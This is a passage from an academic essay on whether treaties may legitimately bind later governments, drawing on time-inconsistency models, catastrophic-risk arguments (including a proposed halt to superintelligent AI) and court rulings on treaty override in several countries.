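Another argument for treaties is that a country may have reason to distrust its own future governments. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik studied the negotiations of 1949 and 1950 over the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, which were long-established democracies, resisted a court with compulsory powers. France, Italy and West Germany, which had only recently recovered democratic government, supported one. Moravcsik concluded that governments accept outside supervision when they consider the danger from a future government at home worse than the loss of their own discretion.

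Ginsburg, in *Locking in Democracy*, makes a similar argument about constitutions that give force to international law. A large enough domestic majority can change an ordinary constitutional rule, but an international obligation puts a policy beyond the control of any actor inside the country. This gives governments more to lose by backsliding, and it may persuade groups that fear persecution to trust the new regime. A new democracy also has no record of keeping its word, so a demanding procedure for approving treaties can show foreign governments that support at home is wide. Ginsburg finds that new democracies tend to be more open to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. Iraq's 2005 constitution, by contrast, dropped a guarantee of rights under customary law and kept only those in treaties that Iraq had accepted.

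This kind of entrenchment is the easiest to defend, but it is less clear that it works. Greece was a party to the European Convention when army officers seized power there in 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the regime, and the European Commission of Human Rights found that it had tortured prisoners. Greece renounced the Convention in December 1969 and returned only after the dictatorship fell in 1974. The treaty exposed and isolated the regime but did not remove it. Such a treaty is probably better at restraining an elected government that still cares about its standing abroad than a government that has already given up on elections.

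### A government that distrusts every successor

Economists call a preference time-inconsistent if it changes predictably once the moment to act arrives. In a well-known example, a government promises low taxes on capital so that firms will build factories. Once the factories are built, it can raise the tax without losing them, and firms that foresee this don't build them. The government would do better if it could not break its promise. In the simplest version, the government wants what its citizens want, so anything that helps it keep its promise also helps them.

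Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, apply the idea to environmental treaties and derive the inconsistency from changes of government. Cutting pollution costs public money, and a party values that money more when it is in office, because it then decides how to spend it. Let b be the weight that a party in office gives to the cost of cuts, Δ the part of that weight that disappears in opposition, and p the party's chance of holding office in any later period. Apart from ordinary discounting of the future, the party counts the cost of later cuts at only a fraction β of the cost of the same cuts today:

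β = 1 − (1 − p)Δ/b

It still counts the harm from pollution in full, so it would like later governments to cut 1/β times as much as they will choose to. Each later government will think the same about those that follow it, and make an exception for itself. If Δ is 0.4b, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of holding office later (p) | β | Extra cuts the government wants from its successors | Largest extra cuts it would accept in a treaty |
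|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.96 | 4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.80 | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.64 | 56 per cent | 113 per cent |

A government that could bind its successors by domestic law would not need a treaty to do so. Harstad and Kessler assume that it cannot, because the next government would repeal the law. Their treaty takes effect one period after signature, so the signing government escapes the burden of complying. They show that fewer countries would join if the duties began at once.

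The wish to bind successors can enlarge a treaty. In the standard theory, at most three countries will join an agreement that maximizes its members' joint gains, since each does better to stay out and enjoy the others' efforts. With present bias the largest stable membership m becomes

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/r²)

where r is the harm that a unit of pollution does in each other country, relative to the harm at home. If β is 0.8 and r is 0.1, the limit rises from three countries to eight. But for a problem like climate change, where Harstad and Kessler set r at 1, it stays at three however small β becomes. Self-binding does most for agreements on problems that each country largely suffers at home.

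The result changes if a treaty requires the same of each member regardless of how many join. The usual theory predicts that no country will sign such a convention, because joining does not make the others do more. With enough present bias, every country signs. Harstad and Kessler cite the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, which began in 1975 with 23 members and now has 172. Each had to list at least one protected wetland in its territory. Governments' wish to bind their successors could explain why so many joined, but so could prestige or the help that the convention offers its members. A very strong bias works against treaties, because a government that hardly cares about the future will not fear retaliation. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this year before any bias, an agreement that maximizes joint gains is self-enforcing only if β is above 0.11.

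How much of this benefits voters depends on whose welfare counts. Harstad and Kessler judge outcomes by the payoffs of the first generation of governments and leave out elections. Consider two parties with equal numbers of supporters, with one or the other always in office. If all the supporters count equally, the average weight of the cost is 0.8b, and the best treaty requires 25 per cent more cuts than governments would make unprompted. A government with a one-in-ten chance of returning to office wants 56 per cent more. It wants the additional cuts because its opponents will probably have to pay for them, not because it cares more about pollution.

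With β at 0.8 and an ordinary discount factor of 0.9, the equations imply that the treaty with the 25 per cent increase also benefits the later governments it binds. Each loses a little by complying during its own term but gains about seven times as much from the treaty's constraints on the governments after it. It would prefer to be exempt, but would rather keep the treaty than see it scrapped. This is the best case for binding a successor, because the successor has its own reason to want the rule.

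### A government that expects to lose

Now suppose that the parties simply disagree. On a scale from 0 to 100, the green party wants pollution cuts of 80 and its rival wants 40, and neither will change its mind in office. The green party governs now but has only a 30 per cent chance of winning the next election. Without a treaty, it can expect an average gap of 28 points between policy and its ideal (0.7 × 40). A treaty that fixes cuts at 80 reduces that gap to zero. If the rival then wins because most voters want 40, the treaty keeps policy 40 points away from what they want.

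Harstad and Kessler remark that a similar logic applies to a "green" government worried about a "brown" successor. This is true of the incentive to sign, but their result about welfare does not carry over, because the green party's gain here is its rival's loss, and whether voters gain depends on which party is right about pollution. Such a commitment is strategic entrenchment. By contrast, a commitment helps voters overall if supporters of the later government also do better with it, judged by their own preferences.

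Elections can distort treaties in other ways. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, model incumbents who negotiate with re-election in mind and tend to agree to more than they otherwise would, in treaties so weak that their countries may not carry them out in full. Harstad and Kessler also describe a variant in which a brown government negotiates an unpopular treaty that only its green opponent would ratify, to give voters a reason to keep it in power. Because politicians in these models pursue office, even a treaty that both sides signed willingly is weak evidence that voters wanted it.

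### Telling the two apart

A government that signs a treaty just before a likely defeat may be trying to constrain the opposition or simply to bind whoever comes next. The formula for β predicts this timing even when the government's opponents share its aims, because a lower chance of returning to office strengthens the wish to bind future governments. Duties that begin only after the election are consistent with either motive. So is a treaty that brings little in return from abroad, since a government may join a convention of the Ramsar type purely to discipline later governments, including those of its own party.

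The opposition's attitude before the election is more informative. If both parties want clean rivers but neither trusts the other with the budget, the opposition should be willing to accept the same terms. Neither its consent nor its refusal is conclusive, because a weak opposition may agree under pressure, as Chile's democratic parties did in 1989, and opposition parties sometimes vote against things they support to deny the government a success.

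The terms themselves are harder to disguise. A lock-in that ends once the partner has recovered its costs fits the purpose of reassurance. If it runs for decades longer, or the exit charge far exceeds what the partner would lose, the signatories need another explanation. Another test is whether they would accept the same terms if they were ahead in the polls. A party confident of governing for the next ten years would hesitate to give up its own freedom for no benefit.

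The best evidence comes after power changes hands. If the former opposition could easily leave the treaty but stays, it probably sees some value in it. If leaving would be ruinous, its staying proves nothing, so governments that make leaving very damaging also destroy the evidence that might have vindicated them. Observers can identify the extremes with some confidence, but many treaties lie in between, because a government can sincerely want to reassure a partner and also enjoy constraining its opponents.

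### What deserves entrenching

Posner and Vermeule would give less weight to motives. They argue for dropping the traditional rule against entrenching ordinary statutes, so that legislatures are free to do it within constitutional limits. The problem of the unbuilt factories shows the appeal of this, since a legislature that could rule out a new factory tax for ten years might not have to pay investors a subsidy in advance. But judging each case on its merits leaves the decision to the current majority, which is the body most likely to overrate its own policy.

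Some constitutional theorists focus instead on how a rule was made. The American scholar Bruce Ackerman holds that a people mobilized for a great constitutional decision has more authority than an ordinary legislature, and may therefore entrench almost anything, including a ban on alcohol or a compulsory religion. *Democratic revisability* rejects this view because political elites write most constitutions, and a referendum only lets voters accept or reject a finished text. Voters can also target minorities, as the Swiss did when they banned the building of minarets.

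*Democratic revisability* argues that a rule's content can justify entrenching it. An entrenched rule provides a standard for judging whether a majority's laws can be justified to everyone, including the people who lost the vote. A majority that could rewrite the standard whenever it passed a law would not be bound by it. This answers part of Waldron's case. People disagree about which principles to adopt, and they should settle the matter democratically, but it does not follow that the ordinary legislature should settle it afresh each time.

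Even rules about elections can fail this test. Chile's military government left behind a system in which each district elected two members and the leading list won both seats only if it had twice the votes of the next. Coalitions with 60 and 35 per cent of the vote would therefore get one seat each. Changing the system required a four-sevenths majority in both chambers, which gave the right a veto over reform until 2015. A constitution may reasonably protect free elections and equal votes from a simple majority, but not one particular way of counting votes.

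Many treaties on arms, pollution and trade do more than record one government's preferences, but they don't protect democracy either. The case for binding later governments to them depends mainly on what the other parties gave up in return, and it weakens once those parties have recovered their losses.

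## Catastrophic harm as a reason to bind later governments

Later governments may be obliged to keep a treaty that prevents a catastrophe even after the other parties have recovered their costs, because the danger can outlast any investment. Four arguments support this view. Writers on nuclear weapons, climate change and AI often treat them as one, but the arguments depend on different facts and justify binding later governments to different degrees.

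### Damage that no later vote can undo

The case for revisability depends on a new majority being able to repair what an old one did. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, points out that this takes more than a right to repeal, because a decision is reversible only if repeal also restores the choices people had before. A parliament can vote to close every nuclear reactor, for example, but its successors must still store the waste safely for some ten thousand years. Andrae, following the sociologist Claus Offe, treats this as strict irreversibility. The irreversibility is only factual when a return is possible but the cost deters everyone, as with undoing a currency reform.

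The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people have learned to manage fires, cars and many diseases by trial and error, but cannot learn from an error that kills everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues apply this argument to AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and police states, but not systems able to disempower it permanently.

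If they are right, a ban on building such systems protects more choices than it removes, because a later government may be able to lift the ban but could not undo the catastrophe. This holds only if later governments can realistically lift the ban. A treaty that is ruinous to leave is itself factually irreversible. The argument also applies only to the irreversible step, not to everything connected with it. It supports a rule against starting a nuclear war far better than it supports a particular emissions target for 2035, since a later government could make up for a missed target, at least for a while, by cutting more afterwards.

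### Keeping self-government possible

A catastrophe could also destroy a people's ability to govern itself, even if most of its members survived. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson based a theory of democratic duty on that ability. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson, 2010) argues that living citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process for later citizens, who will need some way of deciding together whatever their preferences. Thompson doubts that living citizens could be trustees of everything later people might want. Nobody knows what the citizens of 2150 will think about national parks, though we can safely assume they won't want foul air.

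Thompson offers two versions of the duty, the milder of which adapts John Locke's rule that a person may take land from the common if "enough, and as good" remains for others. It requires a generation to leave its successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. The more demanding version requires a generation to give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own. Under either version, preventing nuclear war is a democratic duty as well as a humanitarian one, because a war could leave a country without courts, electoral rolls or a parliament. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, similarly treats climate change as a threat to the foundations of democratic self-government. Slower damage also matters, because, as Thompson observes, democracies depend on customs that take a long time to grow, and citizens who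 lose confidence in their form of government may never regain it.

The theory permits some binding, since a rule against all constraints would also exclude those that later majorities wish they had. But it permits only constraints that a majority needs to reach a settled and informed judgement. Thompson would leave later citizens free to adopt a new electoral system, even one that changed what counts as a majority. A treaty against a weapon that could end elections would easily meet the theory's requirement. A treaty that fixed a carbon price for forty years would not, unless its supporters could show that a lower price would endanger democracy and not just make people poorer.

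### Harm to people without a vote

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, whose people could not vote in American elections. People not yet born are in a worse position, since no voting reform could include them. Emmelhainz concludes in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that political decisions are at least partly illegitimate if they fail to account for their effects on future generations. Caney argues in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* that short-term politics leads governments to neglect both their responsibilities to future people and the long-term interests of living citizens.

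Thompson explains why elections make this neglect likely. Most people prefer benefits that come soon. Representatives answer to living people and want results before their terms end. Older voters are numerous, so public money tends to go to them. Thompson also argues that a country cannot put its own descendants ahead of foreigners very far into the future, because the further ahead one looks, the harder it is to tell which people alive today will be the ancestors of its citizens.

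It is hard to say how a reckless policy wrongs people who do not yet exist. An energy policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so it affects which children are born. The inhabitants of a depleted world would never have existed under a more careful policy, so they can hardly complain that the reckless one made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Trusteeship avoids it because the duty is to preserve a democratic process for later citizens, whoever they are. But extinction would leave no later citizens, so the objection to it must rest on the harm to the people it kills or on the value of humanity continuing.

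Harm to outsiders weakens a later government's objection to being bound. A government that says only its own voters should decide whether to resume nuclear tests ignores most of the people the fallout would reach. But the government that signed the treaty had no mandate from those people either. The argument therefore supports protecting outsiders from every government, without giving special authority to whichever government acted first.

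Future generations can be given some protection without a treaty. Thompson considers two plans for reserving seats in parliament for their representatives. One would give members of environmental groups a second vote to fill these seats. The other would give every citizen a second vote but let the state decide which parties could stand. He objects that the plans sacrifice equal votes or free association, and that the unborn still could not hold anyone to account. He instead suggests independent commissions or assemblies of citizens chosen more or less at random, drawing on the example of the Roman Republic's tribunes, who could veto laws to protect the plebeians. Such a body could defend a treaty against a careless government, or recommend leaving one that had begun to harm the people it was meant to protect.

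### When one exit exposes everyone

Against some dangers, every country's protection depends on the least careful one. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to stop without wider enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. A few voters in one state could therefore remove everyone else's protection, which is a reason to bind later governments, even though those voters' power to block an amendment is a reason against doing so.

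The argument from catastrophic harm is strongest where one actor could cause the whole catastrophe, though even there, binding successor governments does not restrain countries that never joined. Few dangers are like this. Climate change depends on total emissions, so other countries' cuts still reduced warming after the United States left the Paris Agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, which made the world more dangerous but did not release the other parties from the treaty or make their restraint worthless.

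Exit can also undo protection over time. Oren Perez argues in Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022) that climate change, asteroid impacts and AI safety all require work by many governments in succession. Each generation is tempted to leave the effort to the next. Voters also have less reason to make sacrifices now if they expect later governments to give up, an excuse that a credible commitment would remove.

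Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, tested the idea with chains of participants who inherited a common pool from those before them. Many were willing to pay for a mechanism that bound later participants to keep cooperating. Chains with the mechanism preserved the pool more often, and later participants tended to keep using the mechanism. This is evidence that people do not automatically resent an inherited constraint. But the value of a shared pool is easy to see, while treaties usually break down over whether the danger is real or the sacrifice worthwhile.

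### An invented calculation

The arguments give no indication of how large a risk has to be. A simple model helps, though every number in it is invented. Let p be the chance that a successor leaves a treaty wrongly, and q the chance that leaving would be right. Let r be the chance that a wrongful exit causes the catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of being held in wrongly. Binding is better on average if

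p × r × L > q × C

If p is 0.2, q is 0.3, L is 1,000 and C is 50, the right side is 15 and the left side is 200 × r, so binding is the better choice only if r exceeds 7.5 per cent. Changing any one of these values moves the threshold a good deal.

| Assumption changed | Binding wins if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 per cent |
| The catastrophe is ten times worse (L = 10,000) | 0.75 per cent |
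| A wrongful exit is less likely (p = 0.05) | 30 per cent |
| Leaving is more often right (q = 0.6) | 15 per cent |
| Being held in wrongly costs more (C = 200) | 30 per cent |
| The treaty prevents only half of wrongful exits | 15 per cent |

The last row matters because reckless governments are the most likely to break a treaty, while a careful government with a good reason to leave may feel obliged to stay. The treaty could then have all of its drawbacks but only half of its benefits.

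The number of countries also matters. Suppose ten countries face the same odds, and a wrongful exit by any one could bring the catastrophe on all of them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves wrongly is 89 per cent, and the threshold, counting all ten countries' losses and costs, falls to 1.7 per cent. If they always leave or stay together, the threshold returns to 7.5 per cent. Binding is therefore more valuable in a treaty whose members have very different politics than in one among allies who tend to follow one another.

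### Who may choose the numbers

Suppose the government signing a treaty puts r at 10 per cent, and eight years later its successor, drawing on the research done since, puts r at 2 per cent. Both can use the formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions. A lock-in gives legal force to the older, less informed estimate. That makes sense only if something is likely to distort the later judgement, such as pressure from an industry that would profit from exit.

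Estimating the chance of a wrongful exit is even more problematic, because the signing government is judging how foolish its rivals are. A government that regards all disagreement as reckless will set p high and q low, and almost any strategic entrenchment will then count as justified under the formula.

The problem remains if experts make the estimates. Finke considers a council of AI safety specialists whose approval would be needed to loosen restrictions, and expects that states might reject its judgement, perhaps because they worry more about unemployment than the council does or are willing to run a larger risk. Thompson argues that in a democracy citizens should have a voice in making the law whether or not they hold the right principles of justice or utility. Voters can use the calculation to see what they would have to believe to favour binding, but it gives no one the authority to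 decide those beliefs for them.

Experts also disagree, about AI more than about most subjects. Governments should not wait for experts to agree before making binding commitments, though some critics conclude from the disagreement that they should. If half of the specialists put r at 1 per cent and half at 20, and nobody can tell which half to trust, the average is 10.5 per cent, which is above the threshold in the first row of the table. Waiting would mean acting as though the lower figure were correct. Disagreement does affect how long a treaty should bind. If five years of research could show which group is right, there is a good case for a five-year restraint but a poor one for a fifty-year restraint.

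Governments have accepted intrusive treaties before without precise estimates of the risk. According to Finke, John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or more, and strong belief in the danger helps to explain why states agreed to international inspection of their nuclear facilities. But those states had already seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima. Advocates of an AI treaty have to persuade people with weaker evidence, because no AI system has permanently disempowered humanity.

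### Emergency powers and their time limits

Governments can gain power by exaggerating dangers or by abusing real ones. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, argues that legitimacy depends partly on a government's ability to keep people safe, which in an emergency may conflict with democracy and individual rights. He cites the limits on movement and association during the COVID-19 pandemic, and holds that climate change may require a similarly authoritarian approach. He means this as a reason to act early, before a crisis arises that only such methods could solve. A later government could still use his argument to justify authoritarian measures and ignore his warning to act early.

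Other writers doubt that giving up democracy would make people safer. Lazar and Wallace write that climate disasters undercut democratic legitimacy but that "authoritarianism is not the answer". *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), a reply in the *Journal of Democracy*, agrees with them on this and adds that fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in both autocracies and democracies.

Democracies that allow emergency powers normally set time limits on them. In South Africa a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 per cent. Bruce Ackerman has proposed a steeper scale, with renewals every two months that require 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. These rules make supporters of a measure find the votes to keep it, while entrenchment puts the burden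 on opponents.

There are two good reasons to treat a treaty differently from emergency powers. First, emergency powers let officials do more to citizens, and the officials who hold them have an interest in keeping them. A treaty against nuclear tests mainly limits what governments may do, so it is harder to abuse. Second, many emergencies pass, but the knowledge of how to build a bomb remains. A fixed end date also has the drawback Madison saw in expiring laws. Finke points out that AI companies could spend the final years of an agreement preparing to expand.

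Neither reason covers every catastrophic-risk treaty. Some treaties need inspectors, surveillance or limits on what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues, for example, would restrict certain research as well as large computing projects. Those powers affect citizens directly, so the case for time limits applies to them. Each renewal also has to require a real decision, because renewals can become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and American presidents renewed it for more than forty years.

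The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with what amounted to a 25-year trial period, after which a conference would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In 1995, when few of the politicians who had negotiated it were still in office, the parties extended it indefinitely. The extension bound later governments too, but it was based on 25 years of experience with the treaty, which is a better basis for such a commitment than a prediction made at signature.

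### When the restraint is the irreversible mistake

In 2019 Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been harmless or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He discussed effective global governance as one remedy. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay, replies that giving a global government so much power would probably raise existential risk overall. If a world government turned tyrannical, there would be no neighbouring states to resist it or shelter its exiles.

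This changes the invented calculation. Suppose that being held in wrongly carries a chance s of a different catastrophe, just as bad as the first. Binding then wins only if

p × r × L > q × (C + s × L)

With the original numbers and s at 5 per cent, the threshold for r rises from 7.5 to 15 per cent. Making the catastrophe worse no longer drives the threshold towards zero, because r must exceed 1.5 times s however large L becomes. Supporters of a treaty therefore can't win the argument just by describing a terrible enough disaster, because their opponents can describe one too.

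Restraints can also do harm that falls short of catastrophe. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Perez warns that lock-in may preserve bad policies and undemocratic institutions. The article describes commitments written into self-executing software that nobody can revoke, like a bet with oneself that charges a credit card when sensors detect failure. Courts, parliaments and civil disobedience would have little effect on such a system. Perez therefore wants stricter deliberation that considers future generations' interests before a lock-in begins, and a way to release it afterwards.

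Defenders of narrower agreements can fairly reply that a ban on one technology is not a world government. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but consider the present course more dangerous. They also accept that it would forgo some benefits of AI. Most of those benefits would still be available later, but not to patients who died during a halt from diseases that better AI would have cured. Those deaths have to count among the harms of waiting.

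### Acting now without binding anyone

Even if a danger is as large as claimed, one can still ask why it justifies control over later voters. A government can build telescopes, stockpile vaccines and pay for safety research during its own term. These measures leave its successors with more choices, and a successor that thinks them a waste can stop funding them.

Governments can also make a reversal harder without forbidding it. Perez's article on Verfassungsblog gives the example of climate laws in Britain and New Zealand, which work through publicity. In each country, an independent body reports on the government's progress, and parliament reviews the reports. A later majority could abolish the independent body by ordinary legislation, but it would have to do so openly and would probably suffer politically. The article cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific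 body on the subject, which found that 56 of 194 countries had direct climate laws, covering 53 per cent of emissions in 2020.

A government can deal with some dangers without binding its successors. If a single mission can deflect an asteroid, the government that launches it needs nothing from later ones. Emissions cuts need many governments in a row, but a reversal in one country usually delays progress rather than cancelling it. The objection to binding later governments is much weaker for nuclear tests or dangerous AI projects, because nothing a government does this year can stop a later one from starting them, and protection depends entirely on continued restraint. Even so, a government that needs its successors' cooperation should first try giving them reasons to cooperate, such as access to a partner's technology or credible inspections of a rival.

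### What a particular treaty would have to show

A particular treaty must meet four conditions to justify binding later governments, because high stakes in general are not enough. Its supporters should have to show that it meets them, since they are asking for an exception to the principle that later governments can revise earlier decisions.

To justify binding later governments, the harm a treaty aims to prevent must be severe enough to outweigh their loss of choice. Most trade disputes don't meet this standard, but nuclear war clearly does. The outcomes of climate change range from damaging to catastrophic, so justifying a treaty aimed at the worst outcomes requires evidence of how likely they are.

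The harm must also be irreversible. Politicians tend to call anything they want to keep irreversible, and Andrae quotes the president of the European Central Bank saying this of the euro in 2012. People also disagree in good faith about harder cases, such as global warming. Thompson considers its damage almost certainly irreversible, whereas Andrae regards such statements as highly uncertain. If later governments could repair most of the damage at a bearable cost, the usual argument for letting them revise commitments applies.

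A binding treaty has to hold governments that would otherwise leave, and their staying has to reduce the danger. It fails if a reckless government would break it, or if a country outside it could cause the same catastrophe. Supporters of the AI halt have to show that inspectors could detect cheating and that countries that refused to join could not develop the AI themselves.

Finally, there must be no less binding alternative that would protect people about as well. Nuclear treaties suggest that this condition is hard to meet. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, lets a party that cites extraordinary events leave on three months' notice, as does the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No state has left the test ban, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some investment treaties,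 with far less at stake, bind a state for ten or fifteen years. The nuclear record does not prove that short notice is always enough, because the major powers had other reasons to keep their word. But anyone who wants to bind states for longer against another danger should be able to say what would go wrong with three months' notice. For example, a state might finish a dangerous project before the others could respond.

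## What constitutions and courts allow

Courts in several democracies have had to decide what happens when a new parliament wants to break a treaty that an earlier one accepted. Most distinguish the treaty's effect in domestic law from the state's duty to the other parties. A few have also asked whether the earlier government had the authority to make such a rigid commitment.

### Britain: no parliament can bind the next

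The British rule follows from the view that Parliament has unlimited power to make law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that this view has two possible meanings. One is that a parliament can do anything, including permanently limit Parliament's power, which would leave its successors with less power than it had. The other is that every parliament has the same full power and can do anything except reduce the power of the next. British courts have generally followed the second version, which favours later voters.

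British ministers conclude treaties, and the House of Commons can delay ratification. A treaty does not change domestic law until a statute puts it into effect, and any later parliament can repeal that statute. The courts read ambiguous statutes to fit the country's treaties, but they will not set aside a clear statute that conflicts with them.

None of this releases the country from its international obligations. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the European Convention. The Commons voted in 2011, by 234 to 22, to keep the ban. British courts could declare the statute incompatible with the Convention but had to go on applying it, and the country remained in breach until 2018, when the other governments in the Convention system accepted small administrative changes. Defying the ruling cost Britain little because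 the European court declined to award the prisoners damages. If Britain had breached a trade agreement instead, its trading partner could have retaliated with tariffs.

### The United States: the later law prevails

Under the American Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. It then becomes the supreme law of the land, as federal statutes are. The Supreme Court gives treaties and statutes equal rank, so when they conflict, American courts apply the later one.

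Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for twelve years, was barred from returning to the United States under this rule. He had gone to visit China with an official certificate entitling him to return. In October 1888, a week before his ship came back, Congress cancelled all such certificates. The Supreme Court accepted that the new law contradicted treaties with China but upheld it, because the last "expression of the sovereign will" had to control. Hohnerlein notes that the court based Congress's power on sovereignty. The Chinese immigrants who lost the treaties' protection had no vote, since Congress had barred them from becoming citizens.

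The court applied the rule again in 1998 to Ángel Breard, a Paraguayan whom Virginia had sentenced to death. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, a right the United States had accepted in a treaty that took effect for it in 1969. But a 1996 statute restricted the claims prisoners could raise late, and the later law prevailed. Virginia executed him although the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to prevent the execution while his case was pending.

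In the United States, a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators vote. Congress can override it in domestic law with an ordinary statute, which needs only a majority in each house and the president's signature. A treaty's domestic force is therefore often easier to remove than to create, which is the reverse of entrenchment. The United States still has a duty to the other countries after the override.

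### Germany: the treaty override decision

The leading German case arose from a married couple's tax return. Under a 1985 treaty, Germany did not tax wages that its residents earned in Turkey. The German parliament, the Bundestag, approved the treaty in 1989. In 2003, four elections later, it limited the exemption to people who could show they had paid the foreign tax or that the other state had waived it. It wanted to stop workers such as pilots, sailors and hauliers from escaping tax in both countries. The treaty contained no such condition, but the new provision applied "irrespective of such treaty".

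The husband had worked in both countries in 2004 and offered no proof, so the tax office taxed all his earnings. The couple lost in the first court. On appeal, the Federal Finance Court concluded that parliament had violated the constitution by breaking its commitment to Turkey, and it referred the question to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. That court upheld the tax by a majority in its *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015*.

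The majority first considered where treaties rank in German law. The constitution, the Basic Law, requires parliament to approve important treaties by federal statute, so these treaties rank as statutes and a later statute can override them. The Basic Law places the general rules of international law above statutes. These rules bind most states whether or not they signed anything, and one of them is that states must keep their agreements. But the judges held that this rule governs relations between states and does not raise every treaty clause to the higher rank. The result is odd from a democratic point of view, because general rules that no German parliament ever approved outrank treaties that parliament did approve.

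"Power in democracy is always temporary in nature", the court wrote, so a newly elected parliament must be able to revise what earlier ones did. Otherwise "political views would be set in stone". The judges added that, under the Basic Law, only the executive can denounce a treaty. A parliament that could neither end a treaty nor legislate against it would have given up its power for good.

The Finance Court had relied on two other principles, the constitution's openness to international law and the rule of law. The majority treated openness mainly as a guide to interpretation, under which judges should prefer a reading of a statute that respects Germany's treaties unless parliament has plainly chosen otherwise. It found the rule of law too broad a principle to change the rank that the constitution gives to treaties. Overriding one clause left Turkey its remedies for breach, and the judges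 doubted that leaving the treaty would have been gentler, since that would have exposed other taxpayers to double taxation.

Justice Doris König dissented. She thought the majority had given parliament "a carte blanche" to break treaties deliberately. In her view, the majority relied on a position the court had adopted in 1957, which no longer suited a country with so many international agreements. She wanted to balance democracy against the duty to keep legal commitments. Under her approach, parliament should consider five things before overriding a treaty: the importance of its aim, the effect on individuals, the urgency of the change, whether there is a lawful way out, and the consequences of the breach. It could go ahead if the government refused to seek a lawful exit, or if none was available within a reasonable time. The court would check this while leaving parliament some room for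 judgement.

The tax failed that standard. König accepted that making people pay what they owed was a worthwhile aim, and she gave little weight to the loss of a tax advantage that neither state had meant to create. But the matter was not urgent, and Germany could have given notice in 2003. It gave notice in July 2009, left the treaty about seventeen months later, at the end of 2010, and obtained a new one that lets it tax wages that neither country has taxed. This lawful route gave parliament most of what it had wanted.

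König has the better argument on these facts, because Germany could leave the treaty without giving a reason and so was not permanently bound by it. The majority is right that parliament cannot itself give notice, but Hohnerlein replies that this problem should not be overstated in a parliamentary system, where a government that depends on parliament's support will rarely refuse to act for it. König's approach is also useful for treaties with long lock-ins. It would let a parliament facing a fifteen-year wait override the treaty much more easily than one facing a year's notice, so negotiators who made exit very hard would weaken the treaty's force in domestic law.

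Hohnerlein doubts that the power to override international commitments gives voters much freedom in practice. Parliaments mostly avoid breaches because they would damage trade and the country's reputation, and an investor who wins compensation from an international tribunal can often enforce the award in domestic courts. He also finds it contradictory for a constitution to let parliament make binding promises and then break them by ordinary statute.

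### Countries that rank treaties above statutes

Other democracies require their courts to apply the treaty. The French constitution of 1958 gives ratified treaties higher authority than statutes if the other side also applies them, but France's highest administrative court did not enforce this rule against later statutes until 1989. Dutch courts must disregard any statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone, although the constitution forbids them to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional.

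| Country | What courts apply when a later statute clearly contradicts a treaty | What a new majority needs to change the law at home |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The statute | An ordinary statute |
| United States | The statute | An ordinary statute |
| Germany | The statute | An ordinary statute |
| France | The treaty | Withdrawal, the partners' consent or a constitutional amendment |
| Netherlands | The treaty, if the provision binds everyone | Withdrawal, the partners' consent or a constitutional amendment |
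| Switzerland | Usually the treaty | A deliberate decision by parliament may be enough, but not against human rights treaties |

Hohnerlein observes that the countries in the lower half of the table are as sovereign as the others, since each could amend its constitution to rank statutes above treaties. Kelsen defended the higher rank of treaties, although his theory of majority rule might suggest the opposite. He argued that the constitutional power to make treaties is a power to make law that one side cannot change alone. A statute that breaks a treaty would then be unconstitutional even if the constitution did not specify which ranks higher.

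In November 2018, two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a popular initiative that would have put the federal constitution above international law and made the government renegotiate conflicting treaties or, if necessary, leave them. A majority can evidently prefer to stay bound when it has a free choice. But opponents had also warned of harm to trade, so the vote does not show how many people supported staying bound on principle.

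### Bavaria: about one parliamentary term

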